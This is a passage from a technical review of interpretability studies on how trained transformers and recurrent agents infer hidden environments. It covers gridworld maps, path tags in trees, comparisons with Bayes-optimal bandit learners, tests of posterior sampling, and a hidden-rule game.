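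One weakness is that the data for the gridworld probes came from the transformer's own training tasks. The network may have learned codes that appeared many times in training, so a good probe score on those codes doesn't guarantee that the same probe would work on new ones. The network does choose well with new codes, so it must represent its location somehow, but that is behavioural evidence, and the probes were meant to provide more than that.

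The other weakness is that masking a single layer can miss information that travels through another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with patching. The language model GPT-OSS-20B acted as an agent on a grid, and the researchers patched in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching all layers always changed the chosen action, but patching one layer never did in 456 runs. Testing only single layers could have suggested that the model ignored its position and its goal.

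The strongest behavioural sign of a map is the network's performance on a shortcut test, where it has to take a direct route to the reward that isn't in its history. It succeeded over 60% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A network that could only retrieve recorded steps would have none to retrieve for the untravelled squares. Coordinates would still work there, because the angle to the goal is defined for those squares too.

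The test used two fixed layouts, each with 100 sets of sensory codes. This is good evidence that the ability doesn't depend on particular codes, but two layouts are too few to show how well the network would do on other shortcuts.

### Marking the path in a tree

A tree has no equivalent of a direction like "north-east". Two locations can be the same distance from the root and have similar surroundings, yet the route between them may go up to the root and back down. Subtracting coordinates would not give the next move, and the network learned a different method.

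Fang and Rajan found that the transformer tags tokens in the history according to whether they lie on the path from the root to the reward. When the query arrives, the last layer needs only the tokens that contain the query state. If these lie on the tagged path, the transformer follows the path towards the reward. Otherwise, it moves by default to the parent, the neighbouring location one step closer to the root.

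This rule is exactly right for a tree, because a tree has only one direct route from any location to the reward. That route goes up until it meets the path from the root to the reward, then follows that path down. So from any location off that path, the correct move is to the parent, wherever the reward is.

For example, in a made-up tree with seven locations, the root R leads to A and B, A leads to C and D, and B leads to E and F.

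| Query state | Best move, reward at D | Best move, reward at F |
|---|---|---|
| R | to A | to B |
| A | to D | to R (parent) |
| B | to R (parent) | to F |
| C | to A (parent) | to A (parent) |
| D | stay | to A (parent) |
| E | to B (parent) | to B (parent) |
| F | to B (parent) | stay |

With the reward at D, the network has to tag only R, A and D, because the default is correct at the other four locations. The default handles more locations in larger trees. A full tree that forks in two at every junction has 127 locations in seven layers. If the reward is in the bottom layer, the path to it includes seven locations, and the default is correct at the other 120. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of the tags, since an agent that always moved to the parent would choose correctly at 94% of locations but would never reach a reward below it. Any test of the tags has to concentrate on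 queries along the path.

The tags are the clearest case so far of a DPT storing the results of computation in its history tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways a token can come to hold features that are useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes features that don't help with the prediction at that token but may help later. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features most useful for the current prediction happen to be the ones that will be useful later. The paper found much less pre-caching in small language models like GPT-2 than in a synthetic task designed to require it, and more in larger language models than in small ones. In the maze transformer, only the query token is trained directly, so there is no prediction to make at the history tokens, and the tags are there because a later query can use them.

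*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) may help explain how a three-layer network can mark a path with up to six corridors. It analyzes a six-layer transformer that solves a related puzzle. The transformer receives a goal and the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, then predicts the path from the root to the goal. It gets the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees. This network only predicts sequences, and the prompt names the goal, so it doesn't have to discover anything by exploring.

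Brinkmann and colleagues found that the first layer joins the two ends of each connection into one token. Each later layer climbs one level from the goal towards the root by finding the connection that leads to the current node and copying its source. They tested this by replacing each attention head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. For longer paths, it also climbs in the same way from several other tokens in parallel and merges the pieces.

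With three layers, climbing one level per layer would cover only two steps, so the maze transformer must use a faster method. Merging pieces of the path would help. The random walk also allows a method that Brinkmann and colleagues' shuffled list doesn't. If the walk starts at the root, the number of trips down a corridor minus the number of trips up it, counted until the walk reaches the reward, is 1 if the corridor is on the path and 0 if it isn't. In the walk R, A, C, A, D, for example, the agent enters and leaves C, so the corridor from A to C has a count of 0, while the corridors from R to A and from A to D each have a count of 1.

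Attention can compare many matching tokens at once, so a count like this doesn't need one layer per level. A shallow network can therefore handle a long path, though this doesn't show that this network uses the count.

When Fang and Rajan restricted attention in the last layer to tokens containing the query state, the network could still make its decision. This is much more informative than blocking a single link, because it cuts off the rest of the history in that layer. But the query token has already passed through two layers, where it could attend to anything, including the reward. To show that the local tags are sufficient on their own, a researcher would have to apply the same restriction to the query token in every layer, whereas Fang and Rajan masked one layer at a time.

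### Why Fang and Rajan reject values and path planning

Fang and Rajan argue that their networks fit neither of reinforcement learning's two standard accounts of how an agent uses experience to choose actions.

The first is value learning. The agent keeps a number V(s) for each state s, its estimate of the future reward from there. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, it updates the number:

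V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α sets the size of the update, and γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Information about the reward spreads back through the maze one step at a time, and the agent chooses moves that lead to higher values. If the transformer imitated this procedure, its activations should contain graded values that fall with distance from the reward. Fang and Rajan looked for such value signals and concluded that standard value learning doesn't explain what the network does.

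Such values might be missing because the tagging rule does not need them. In the small tree with the reward at D, location C is two steps from the reward and E is four steps away. With a reward of 1 discounted by γ = 0.9 per step, their values would be 0.81 and 0.66. The tagging scheme treats them the same, because both are off the path and both call for a move to the parent. Probing for distance among locations off the path is therefore a sharp test, since only a value learner needs to distinguish these distances.

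This is evidence against a stored value function, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that the network computes which action a value learner would eventually prefer. The tags are close to what remains of the values when only the best move is kept. A failed linear probe also can't rule out values encoded non-linearly.

The second account is path planning, in which the agent uses a model of the maze to trace a route from its current state to the goal. If the network planned this way, the steps between the query and the goal should contribute to its decision. Fang and Rajan tested this with an attribution method, which assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for the output, and concluded that the network doesn't plan this way. The results from the last layer of the tree network fit that conclusion, since that layer doesn't need the intermediate locations.

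However, the attribution test could give the intermediate tokens little credit even if the network traced the whole route. The test compares the real input with a baseline that removes only the actions from the history, leaving the states and rewards in place. To trace a route, an agent needs to know which states are connected, and it can learn this from the pairs of states alone. It needs an action only for the first step. A baseline that also removed the states would be a fairer test.

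Fang and Rajan tested for a route that starts at the query, so their test bears on decision-time planning and leaves background planning open. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) distinguishes the two by when the agent plans. Decision-time planning starts from the current state and produces one action. Background planning improves stored estimates for many states in advance, so that the agent can act by looking up the result. Classic versions of background planning store values and compute them by simulating experience from a learned model, which nobody has shown the transformer to do. But the timing matches the tags well, because the network marks the path before it receives the query.

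*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in a different kind of agent, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The whole board is visible, so there is no hidden environment to infer. For each square, a linear probe with only 160 parameters could predict whether the agent would step there later, and from which direction. A second set of probes did the same for the boxes. Both kinds of probe did far better than probes given the raw board.

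Bush and colleagues then watched the decoded arrows form connected routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw the agent abandon routes that wouldn't work. Writing different arrows into the network changed what the agent did. The arrows are much like the tags, since both attach a small piece of a route to a place. But the Sokoban agent builds and revises a route for its current position as it decides, while the tree network has one set of tags for all possible starting points. No one has seen the tree network evaluate an alternative route.

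It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the tree network doesn't search from the query, but it would be too strong to say that it doesn't plan. In the grid, an agent that knows the direction of the goal doesn't need a route, which is a simple explanation for the lack of one.

### How the two solutions fare on the five conditions

The gridworld network comes close to the usual two-step picture, in which a model infers the environment and then the action. It meets the first condition, a readable environment, subject to the doubt about training tasks. The evidence for the second condition, that the environment becomes readable before the action, is suggestive. The map forms without any reward, so it doesn't depend on the action. But position and goal angle are both readable by the second layer, and the angle largely determines the action. The order is hard to establish in a network with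 only three layers.

The evidence only partly supports mediation, the third condition. The masks indicate where the network combines the query and the goal. They don't establish that the history affects the action only through the map, and the last layer can still attend to the raw history.

The tree network is harder to classify. The reward is at the far end of the tagged path, so the full set of tags identifies its location. In that sense, the tags are an estimate of the hidden environment. But each tag also determines the action at one location, so by forming the tags before it receives the query, the network has also done most of the action inference for every possible query. It then only has to look up an entry and apply the default if there isn't one.

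The network seems better described as separating the history from the query, which is a different division from the one between facts about the maze and decisions about what to do. Calling the whole table of moves the "environment representation" would preserve the two-step account but make it much less informative, because the account was supposed to explain that table.

Neither maze provides evidence for the fourth and fifth conditions. Fang and Rajan masked or restricted attention, or removed the reward, but they did not exchange representations between environments anywhere in the paper, including the appendices. They therefore did not show that inserting one environment's map or tags into another run makes the network act accordingly.

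Two experiments on networks trained only to predict come close to the missing tests. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a 48-layer transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the model predicts the next turn. They found a "goal compass", a circular pattern in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. A probe could read this direction with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

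They then changed the compass, which Fang and Rajan did not do with the goal angle. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, again with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but had severe trouble reaching distant destinations. The model's street map is therefore separate from its representation of which way to go. However, the map is stored in the weights and the prompt supplies the destination, so the model infers neither from experience in a new place.

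In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) moved information about a structure that the model had to learn from its context. Llama-3.1-8B read random walks over 16 words, which were connected as either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring. The researchers took the activation at the last word of a grid walk and inserted it into a ring walk that ended on the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the grid's neighbours, even for connections that had never appeared in the ring walk.

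Patching a late layer at the final position is a weak test, because the patch can carry the finished prediction. Both walks also ended on the same word, so the patch wasn't tested with different current positions. Adding a single average "grid minus ring" direction is a better test, because it can't contain the answer for one particular pair of walks. This moved the preference about 45% of the way, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels did almost nothing. But it was much less effective at promoting specific unseen connections. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines some knowledge of the overall structure with recall of individual steps.

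Because the gridworld transformer's representations are aligned across environments, a researcher could test whether the network uses shared coordinates. They could take its representation of a goal at column 4, row 3 in one environment and insert it while the network acts in another environment with unrelated codes. If the network uses shared coordinates, the agent should head for column 4, row 3 of the new grid from every query state. No stored code or recorded step could produce this behavior, because the two environments have none in common.

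The seven-location tree requires a different exchange. A researcher could run the network twice on the same walk through the tree, with the same codes, once with the reward at D and once with it at F. In the D run, the researcher could then replace only the tokens that record steps between A and D with their counterparts from the F run. If the last layer relies on local tags, a query at A should now produce the default move, back to R, while a query at R should still produce a move to A. The agent would then go back and forth between R and A forever, which is wrong for any reward location. If the network instead used a single estimate of the goal, the agent would head for the same place from both locations.

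## Bandit agents compared with a Bayesian learner

One advantage of small bandits over mazes is that a few lines of arithmetic give the exact posterior after every pull. Researchers can therefore compare a trained agent with a perfect Bayesian learner step by step.

If each pull of a two-armed bandit either wins or loses, and the arms' payout rates are independent, the Bayesian learner needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain all the information in the history about the payout rates, so the learner can ignore the order of the pulls.

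This summary is easier to look for in recurrent networks, because their architecture lets the history affect later actions only through a fixed-size memory. The open question is what that memory contains.

### Can each agent simulate the other?

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters. For the bandits, they gave the network its last action and reward as input and used reinforcement learning to train it to maximize reward.

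The benchmark in the bandits was the Bayes-optimal agent, which keeps a sufficient statistic for each arm and pulls the arm with the higher Gittins index, a score that combines the arm's expected reward with the value of the information that pulling it might provide. This agent explores only when that information is worth more than the immediate reward it gives up. A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) instead approximates a posterior sampler, which explores at random in proportion to its uncertainty.

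The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the two agents using a test from theoretical computer science. Both agents are state machines, with an internal state, a rule for updating it after each input, and a rule for producing an output. One machine simulates another if a fixed map translates the second machine's states into the first's, so that the translated states follow the first machine's update rule and give the same outputs. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

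Continuous states can't be expected to match exactly. Mikulik and colleagues fed the same actions and rewards to both agents and trained a small neural network to map one agent's states to the other's, using 500 episodes for training and another 500 for testing. They measured the state error, which is the distance between a translated state and the other agent's actual state. They also measured the output error, which is the difference between what the agents do from the original and translated states. For bandits, this is the difference in expected reward.

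Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent is close to non-linear probing, since it tests whether the map can recover the counts from the network's memory. Translating in the other direction is an intervention. The researchers set the main directions of variation in the network's memory to values predicted from the counts, set everything else to its average, and let the network choose an action from there. This deletes whatever the memory held besides the counts, so if the network acts as before, it didn't need that other information.

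The Bayesian agent could simulate the trained agent with low state and output errors in almost all tasks. When the trained agent simulated the Bayesian one, the output error was often noticeable. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates its results.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network's memory contains more than it needs. A Bayesian predictor of coin flips tracks only the counts of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network might be in two different states. The network's states could then be mapped to the counts, but not the reverse, because the same counts would correspond to two network states. Training does not penalise the extra detail.

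Even in the direction where the mapping worked, the state error for the bandits was often no lower after training than before it. An untrained recurrent network with a large memory tends to put every history in a different state, and a flexible map can then compute the counts from those states. The share of variation in the main directions was also about the same in one of the bandits, at 97% before training and 96% after. Low state error is therefore poor evidence of a learned Bayesian estimate here. The output results are stronger evidence, although they don't detect differences in action that don't reduce reward.

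### Optimal behaviour without a minimal belief

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, asked whether a different training objective would remove the extra detail. They compared two recurrent agents of the same size, each with a 256-unit memory followed by a narrow layer (the bottleneck) of 4 to 16 numbers, depending on the task. The ordinary agent learned from reward alone. In the other agent, the memory and bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network learned to act from the bottleneck.

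The three-environment bandit from earlier shows why prediction might help. After win, win, loss on arm 1, the immediate choice doesn't depend on how a probability of 0.89 is split between environments A and C. But the chance that arm 2 pays is 0.27 if all of that probability is on A and 0.53 if it is all on C. A network that has to predict what arm 2 would pay therefore benefits directly from representing the split.

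Kuo and colleagues also studied tasks other than stationary bandits. In one, the arms switch between better and worse reward rates, so recent pulls count for more. In Tiger, a standard test problem, the agent chooses between two doors. One hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing, for a penalty of 1. In some versions the tiger moves. In the cart task, the agent steers towards a goal on one of two sides and must infer which side from noisy rewards.

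The hardest test of exploration was the oracle bandit. One of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, pays even less, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5. With six pulls, an agent that pulls the oracle first collects 25.55 on average before discounting, compared with 14.4 for an agent that tries the ten arms in turn until it finds the good one.

The table gives the state errors at the bottleneck, multiplied by 100. Each pair lists the ordinary agent first and the agent trained on prediction second.

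| Task | Ordinary agent near optimal? | Network state to Bayesian state | Bayesian state to network state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Yes | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, unequal payouts | Yes | 0.34 / 0.93 | 3.49 / 1.45 |
| Moving tiger, 80% reliable listening | Yes | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 |
| Cart with hidden goal | Yes | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 |
| Oracle bandit | No | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 |

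In four of these tasks, the ordinary agent acted almost optimally while its state departed from the minimal Bayesian belief. Prediction reduced the error in mapping the Bayesian state to the network's state in every row, but in the switching bandit and the moving-tiger task, the belief was slightly easier to recover from the ordinary agent. The errors in recovering the belief were small for both agents, so the ordinary agent's state contained the belief along with other information.

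The result was different in the oracle bandit, where the ordinary agent learned to ask the oracle but did not use the answer consistently. The recovered belief was also poor, which fits a failure to represent the environment. The cause could also be a failure to act on what the network represents, because reward trained both parts together, and training does little to preserve a belief when the actions based on it are bad.

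The compact belief appeared only in the bottleneck. In the memory layer of the two-armed bandit agents, the error from the Bayesian state to the network was 11.43 for the ordinary agent and 21.37 for the agent trained with prediction, so by this measure prediction made the memory less minimal. Examining only that layer would have led to the opposite conclusion about the training objective.

Prediction was only part of the cause. Training also penalised large changes in the belief from one step to the next, and without this penalty, the error in recovering the belief in the oracle bandit rose from 0.08 to 24.4. Training the memory on the reward signal as well added little.

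When Kuo and colleagues moved agents from 70% to 80% reliable listening in the moving-tiger task, the agent with prediction scored −15.9 and the ordinary one −25.6. They attribute the gap to the better representation, which is plausible, but the two agents also differ in training. Separating the effects of representation and training would require an intervention on the belief.

This evidence is compatible with environment inference in the ordinary agents, because a memory can contain both a good estimate of the payout rates and a record of the order in which the rewards came. It does contradict the stronger claim that the memory is the Bayesian estimate and nothing else. This matters for patching experiments, because moving the whole memory between runs would move the extra detail too.

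### How closely transformers follow the Bayesian rule

Results from recurrent agents may not carry over to transformers. When Wang and colleagues replaced their transformer with an LSTM in a pricing task, regret rose, so the two architectures didn't learn equally good rules. The transformer studies of bandits compare only behaviour.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used tasks with a short list of possible environments, which let them compute the Bayes-optimal decision function (the function that minimises the expected training loss). They compared its decisions with the transformer's on the same histories, 10,000 times per task, in bandits, pricing and stock ordering. The decisions nearly matched, but the differences were larger when there were more possible environments.

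A transformer whose decisions closely match a Bayesian learner's can still earn a different reward. On a bandit with 20 arms and four possible environments, the transformer was greedier than exact posterior sampling, which chose poor arms more often in the early rounds, and it had lower regret over 100 rounds. On a linear bandit, where the action is a pair of numbers, it explored more than posterior averaging, the ideal rule under squared error, and again had lower regret.

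The transformer beat the ideal rule, so it cannot have copied that rule exactly. But the difference may lie entirely in how it turned beliefs into actions. An agent with a perfect posterior that always chose the arm most likely to be best, instead of sampling, would also look greedier than a posterior sampler. These regret curves cannot show whether the difference arises in the supposed environment inference step or the supposed action inference step.

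Wang and colleagues also proved that the averaging rule can have linear regret, meaning that its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A competent bandit algorithm loses less and less per round. Their pricing example, in which the seller charges 1.5 forever, has a counterpart in the linear bandit. The average reward equals the action's first number in one environment and its second number in the other. The training labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so when the two environments are equally probable, the averaging rule chooses (½, ½). The average reward is then ½ in both environments, so the agent cannot learn which one it is in. Its posterior never changes, and it loses ½ every round.

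This second example is weaker than the pricing one. Both numbers can be anything from −1 to 1, so the action (1, 1) is optimal in both environments, and the agent does not need to learn which one it is in. The problem comes from how the labels are chosen among several equally good actions. In the pricing example, each market has a single best price, so the seller has to learn which market it faces.

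To make precise the idea that a trained transformer's small errors serve as exploration, Wang and colleagues proved a bound on regret. Up to constants and logarithms, regret after T rounds is at most

Δ_exploit × T + log k / Δ_explore,

where k is the number of possible environments. Δ_exploit is the most reward that the network's deviations from the ideal rule cost per round. Δ_explore is the least evidence that a round provides for telling the true environment from any other. Deviations cost something, but they can buy evidence.

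If the seller in the pricing example charges 1.6 by mistake, average demand in the two markets differs by 0.08. With random noise of variance 1, each round then adds an average of 0.0032 to the log odds of the true market. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take over 900 rounds. In practice it would take fewer, because any shift in the posterior moves the average price further from 1.5, and sales are more informative at prices further from 1.5. Still, a very accurate network could stay near the bad price for a long time.

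The bound shows that noise could be enough, but it isn't evidence that noise was responsible. The bound assumes that every round provides at least Δ_explore of evidence, which is much of what needs explaining. Its first term also still grows linearly with T. Wang and colleagues call the conditions a stylised model. A direct test would add or remove noise in a trained network and measure how quickly the network identifies the environment.

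### Two properties of every posterior sampler

The 2024 comparison left open whether "nearly matches" is good enough to call the network a posterior sampler, and Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026. Their definition of a posterior sampler keeps the earlier formula for an ideal DPT, which sums posterior times action probability over environments. It allows any prior over the hidden parameter θ, so a network with the wrong prior can still qualify, and any decision rule K that doesn't change with the history. If K is "take the best action in θ", the result is Thompson sampling.

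Two properties follow. First, histories with equal sufficient statistics must give equal action probabilities, because the posterior and K are the same for both, and so the sum is too. For Chen and colleagues' ordinary bandits, the sufficient statistic is each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Their linear bandits have a more compact one because several arms provide evidence about the same hidden vector.

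This property requires that, in the network's implicit model of the world, the reward from an arm depends only on the arm and θ, not on what happened earlier. The model's reward distribution must also belong to the exponential family, which lets a fixed set of totals summarise the data.

The second property is that the action probabilities form a martingale, meaning that their expected future values equal their present values. A Bayesian learner can expect its probabilities to change but can't predict the direction, because its current probabilities should already reflect any change it could predict.

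The three-environment bandit makes this concrete. After win, win, loss on arm 1, the ideal probability of choosing arm 1 is 0.889. Suppose the next pull is of arm 2, which pays with probability 0.4 under the current posterior. A win would lower the probability of arm 1 to 0.778, and a loss would raise it to 0.963. The average is

0.4 × 0.778 + 0.6 × 0.963 = 0.889,

exactly where it started. The same holds for any number of future pulls, provided the imagined rewards come from the agent's own posterior.

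A standard DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it can't simulate this kind of future. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants with an extra output for rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and the reward from that arm. GDPT predicts the next pull and its reward, and is trained on histories generated by Thompson sampling.

### Nearly every test rejected the Bayesian account

Chen and colleagues trained networks the same size as Lee and colleagues' bandit DPT. The training tasks were bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with win-or-lose rewards, and linear bandits. Test histories ranged from 25 to 500 pulls. Another policy chose the pulls in the offline setting, and the network chose its own in the online setting.

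To test the first property, they changed each history without changing its sufficient statistic. Sorting puts the pulls in order of increasing reward. Reward replacement keeps the order of the arms but gives each arm new rewards with the same average. For each combination of network, bandit and history length, they took 5,000 histories, each from a different environment, and tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero.

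To test the martingale property, they fixed one starting history, let the network generate 5,000 continuations of its own pulls and rewards, and checked whether the average probability of each arm had changed.

| Network | Tests of equal statistics that rejected | Martingale tests that rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

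A rejection here means a p-value below 0.05, so a change as large as the one measured would occur less than 5% of the time if the true average change were zero. Most p-values were far smaller, many below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Only two were above 0.05 (0.099 and 0.094), both for GDPT on win-or-lose bandits.

These failures occurred even when the agent performed well. In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, but the two had different action probabilities.

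Sensitivity to the order of the pulls is not the main reason for the violations. Transformers can be sensitive to order because they give each position its own code and earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. Chen and colleagues removed both features from DPT and DPT′, put the pulls in a standard order, and averaged the final vectors over all the pulls. Sorting then had no effect, by construction, but reward replacement still led to rejection at every length, as did all the martingale tests on DPT′.

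An order-blind network could fail the replacement test if it transforms each reward and then averages the results. If the transformation is linear, the average depends only on the total reward. But if the transformation flattens out for large rewards, one reward of 1.6 and one of 0 will give a lower average than two rewards of 0.8. Nobody has checked whether the trained networks do this, but their activations could show it.

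### How large are the violations?

With 5,000 samples, a very small average change is enough to reject the null hypothesis. Chen and colleagues tabulate p-values and plot how far each arm's probability drifts in the martingale tests, but they give no numerical effect size for either kind of test.

Their p-values do allow a rough reconstruction for the first property. The test statistic, Hotelling's T², equals N × d², where N is the number of samples. The quantity d is the average change divided by its standard deviation across histories, taken for whichever combination of arms makes it largest. For the standard DPT:

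| Test | p-value | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit, online, replacement, 25 pulls | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| Normal rewards, offline, sorting, 50 pulls | 3 × 10⁻¹¹² | 0.32 |
| Normal rewards, offline, replacement, 100 pulls | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | above 0.5 |

The strongest of these effects are systematic, not just products of a large sample. But d does not measure how much the probabilities change in absolute terms. If the changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across histories, a d of 0.32 is an average shift of about 0.6 points, and if the standard deviation is 20 points, the average shift is about 6.4. A shift of 0.6 points would hardly matter for most purposes and would be consistent with the near match that Wang and colleagues saw.

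Large changes can also average to zero. If sorting raised the probability of an arm by 30 percentage points in half the histories and lowered it by 30 in the other half, the average change would be zero and the model would pass the test. Reporting the average *absolute* change would fix both problems. It would also allow random shuffling, which Chen and colleagues had to avoid because positive and negative changes would cancel.

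The altered histories also differ from the training data, which is another reason for caution. Rewards almost never arrive in perfect increasing order over hundreds of pulls. In the replacement test, the new rewards come from noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58 before centring, while real rewards vary around an arm's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. An exact posterior sampler would handle such histories correctly. Training does little to teach a network to do so, and the network could fail on them while being almost perfectly Bayesian on ordinary ones.

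The martingale test avoids altered histories, but it is unreliable for DPT′ because that network learns to predict the reward of the *best* arm, not the reward of the arm the agent pulls. In the three-environment bandit, the best arm always wins with probability 0.8. A perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore generate wins 80% of the time on either arm, although arm 2 should win only 40% of the time after win, win, loss. After one simulated pull, its average probability of choosing arm 1 would be 0.899 instead of 0.889. A test with 5,000 continuations would easily detect that difference and reject the network even though it had learned its task perfectly.

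GDPT is the better test case because it learns to predict the rewards of the arms that the agent pulls. It also failed the martingale tests nearly every time, so the results still count against the Bayesian account despite the difficulty with DPT′. That difficulty does make the 80 rejections for DPT′ much weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Each test also covers continuations of a single starting history, so a tiny p-value makes failure nearly certain for that history but not for histories in general.

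### Why neither result settles the question of two steps

Chen and colleagues tested whether the networks are posterior samplers. The two-step account requires only that a network estimate its environment, possibly badly, and then act on that estimate.

A network could follow Bayes' rule in the three-environment bandit but give each pull half the weight of the next one. It would choose arm 1 with probability 0.59 after win, win, loss on that arm, and with probability 0.92 after loss, win, win. The correct probability is 0.89 in both cases. This network would fail a sorting test badly, but it could still hold explicit probabilities for A, B and C and compute every action from them. Swapping those probabilities between runs would then change its actions as the two-step account predicts.

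The network might also be Bayesian but assume a different kind of environment. In Kuo and colleagues' switching bandits, recent rewards deserve more weight because the arms change. A network that made the same assumption in a stationary bandit would depend on the order of the pulls even though it followed Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues account for this by concluding that the first property rules out a posterior sampler only if the network's implicit model of rewards has the assumed form. The martingale property doesn't require that form, but it does require a network that can output its predictions.

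Passing the tests would prove just as little. A network that ignores the history and always gives each of five arms a probability of 0.2 passes both perfectly. It even meets the definition of a posterior sampler, with a rule K that chooses uniformly at random in every environment. Also requiring good performance excludes this network, but on histories of arm 1 pulls it does not exclude the earlier network that only counts wins minus losses.

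Order-blind networks provide another example. If rewards can only be wins or losses, the unordered collection of pulls contains exactly the same information as the counts of wins and losses on each arm. Any order-blind network then has the first property because of its architecture, even with random weights, so testing for that property would not show what the network had learned.

These failures could nevertheless help researchers studying the inside of a DPT, because a correct account of the network has to reproduce them. A researcher could run the network on a history and on a sorted version that changes its choice, and compare the supposed estimate of the payout rates in the two runs. If the estimate shifts by enough to explain the new choice, and patching the original estimate back in restores the original choice, the error arose in environment inference. If the estimate stays the same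 while the choice changes, either the error arose in action inference or the network chose without using that estimate.

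## Agents that must discover a hidden rule or a hidden subgoal

In the mazes and bandits, the hidden quantity was always a fact about the environment, which the network had to infer from the results of actions. If someone else chose the actions in a history, those choices may also reveal what they wanted or how skilled they were. A probe that decodes "the task" from a network's activations may therefore be decoding information about the demonstrator rather than the environment.

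### Inferring an environment or a demonstrator

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is will always open the right box, so anyone who sees the expert choose box 1 can conclude that the prize is there before the box is open. But if a network picks box 1 without knowing where the prize is, its choice is no evidence of the prize's location, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at one half until the network sees the contents.

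Write θ for the hidden configuration, a for the action and o for the outcome. After watching an expert, the posterior is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

After acting on its own, the network should drop the middle term:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where do(a) marks an action chosen without knowledge of θ.

When a model trained to predict experts starts to act, it may wrongly apply the first formula to its own choices. In the example, it would open a box at random and then predict the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. DPTs avoid this error when their training histories meet the compliance condition, which excludes choices by informed experts.

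The term P(a | θ) is also where other facts about the demonstrator come in. Choices depend on the demonstrator's goal and, if the demonstrator is still learning, on its progress. The experiments below differ in which of these the network has to infer:

| Hidden quantity | Main evidence in the history | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Results of actions | Game of Hidden Rules |
| The demonstrator's goal | Choices of an expert who knows the goal | Subgoal navigation |
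| A source learner's progress | How competent the choices are | Algorithm distillation |

In Dark Room, a grid with an invisible goal, a step east could come from an expert walking to the goal, a learner that wrongly expects the goal to be in that direction, or a beginner moving at random.

### Two rules and four shapes

*The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) introduced a puzzle played on a 6 × 6 board. The player moves pieces of different shapes and colours into buckets at the four corners, and a rule known only to the researcher determines which moves the game accepts. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a transformer on a version with just two possible rules:

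| Shape | Bucket under R1 | Bucket under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so one move that fits either rule identifies the correct one, whether the game accepts the move or not. Each episode starts with nine objects on the board. An accepted object disappears, while a rejected one stays. The network receives up to eight previous rounds, including the feedback, followed by the current board, but never the name of the rule. It then outputs the chosen object's two coordinates and a bucket, one at a time.

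The six-layer network first learned to imitate successful moves from a scripted program, mainly so that it would output valid moves. By the end of this stage, its coordinates pointed to an object 99.97% of the time, but its bucket matched the program's only 57.6% of the time. Some mismatches may be harmless, since several moves can be correct on the same board. The network then played 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, in which it chose its own moves. It can learn the rule only from the feedback, so the task requires it to infer its environment.

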